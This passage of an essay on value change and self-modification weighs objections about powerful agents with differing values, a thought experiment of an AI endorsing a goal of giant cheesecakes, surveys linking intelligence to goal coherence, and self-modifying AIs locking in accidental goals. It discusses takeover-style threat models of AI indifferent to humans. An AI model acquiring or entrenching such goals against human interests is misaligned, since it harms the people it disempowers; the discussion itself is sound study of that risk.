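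One reader of the essay objected to treating every powerful agent with different values as a threat. By that reasoning, population growth should be bad for everyone alive, since each new person wants something different and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The objection is fair for agents of roughly equal strength who can trade with each other. But Carlsmith is worried about power so unequal that the weaker side has nothing to offer. He adds that a balance of power among several dominant agents would not help people if none of those agents cared about them.

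### Confidence, understanding and contentment

Another of Suber's readers thought that hardly anyone except experimenters would agree to a modification without being very confident of the result. But people can be confident that a modification will have the effect they want while knowing little about its other effects. Patients who took dopamine agonists to help with movement were right that the drugs would do so, and people who buy a Fitbit are right that it will make them walk more. Competition may also push people to accept more risk than they would like, as it already does with athletes who take untested drugs.

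The same reader thought that Suber had the order wrong and that knowledge would arrive together with the tools, because preferences are so complicated that anyone able to change them precisely would already understand nearly everything about them. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon be able to give herself a lasting love of Bach and change nothing else. Accidents are still possible, because a tool can target brain cells precisely without giving its user precise control over preferences. The researchers who made rats return to a rod that shocked them could choose which cells to stimulate and when, to within a fraction of a second, but they weren't certain why the rats kept going back.

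The reader's last point was that an accidental change of values might not matter, because you don't know beforehand that it is coming and you are glad afterwards that it happened. But people often know that there is a risk of an accident without knowing when it will come, as drivers do. And not everyone is glad afterwards. The woman with the stimulator begged for help, and Suber's machine hated its migraines.

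Even if the changed person really is content, that tells us little about whether the change was good. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it examines this goal, it approves, because having the goal leads to more of the cheesecakes it wants. Any settled goal would pass this test, whether it was learned from experience or produced by a surgical error. Contentment may be a reason to leave a harmless person alone, as Suber thinks, but it doesn't protect other people from a harmful goal.

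### Whether greater ability brings steadier goals

If people became steadier and more single-minded as they became more intelligent, anyone who greatly increased their own intelligence would move closer to being a runaway optimizer. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein looked for this pattern in an informal survey in 2023. He asked one group to rank animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another to rank them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single, consistent set of goals explains what they do. The more intelligent the first group ranked something, the less coherent the second group tended to rank it.

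Using separate groups meant that nobody's opinion about intelligence could directly shape their answer about coherence. But the survey was small and measured impressions, not behaviour. People may see an ant as coherent because they know little about its life, and a famous politician as incoherent because newspapers report the politician's contradictions. A clever person also has more opportunities to be inconsistent, since she can take up more activities, such as law, chess and gardening, and neglect some of them. A 2026 follow-up, *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how AI models behave and found that the longer the models reasoned, the less consistent their mistakes became. Larger models were more consistent in some tests and less so in others.

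The Dutch experiment with coloured accounts is weak evidence for the opposite, since people with more education chose slightly more consistently. Both results compare different people, so neither shows what would happen to one person who became much more intelligent.

Emulation is one way this might happen. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that an uploaded person could raise their own intelligence and then prevent AI from killing everyone. Sotala mentions research on artificial replacements for parts of the brain, and the more speculative idea of an "exocortex", an implant that would gradually take over the work of the cortex. He notes that people have long improved themselves in a limited way, by inventing tools and forms of organization that helped them invent better ones, but that the core of the human brain has stayed the same.

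Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that keeps modifying itself to settle into goals that hardly change. Which goals it settles on could depend on small accidents. They know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had on a particular day when they were about six, and who doubt that they would have had the same thought, or that it would have mattered as much, a few days later. If something similar happened to a person who could edit herself, a passing mood in the first week might decide what she wanted for the rest of her life. In that case, greater intelligence would make her goals steadier, but only after a period in which they were unusually easy to disturb.

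Greater ability might also make parts of an enhanced person's character seem unnecessary. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the example of curiosity, which is a rough guide to which information will turn out to be useful. A mind able to calculate that directly might remove the impulse as obsolete. But people tend to value their curiosity for its own sake, so an enhanced person would have a reason to keep hers, unless the enhancement had already stopped her from valuing it.
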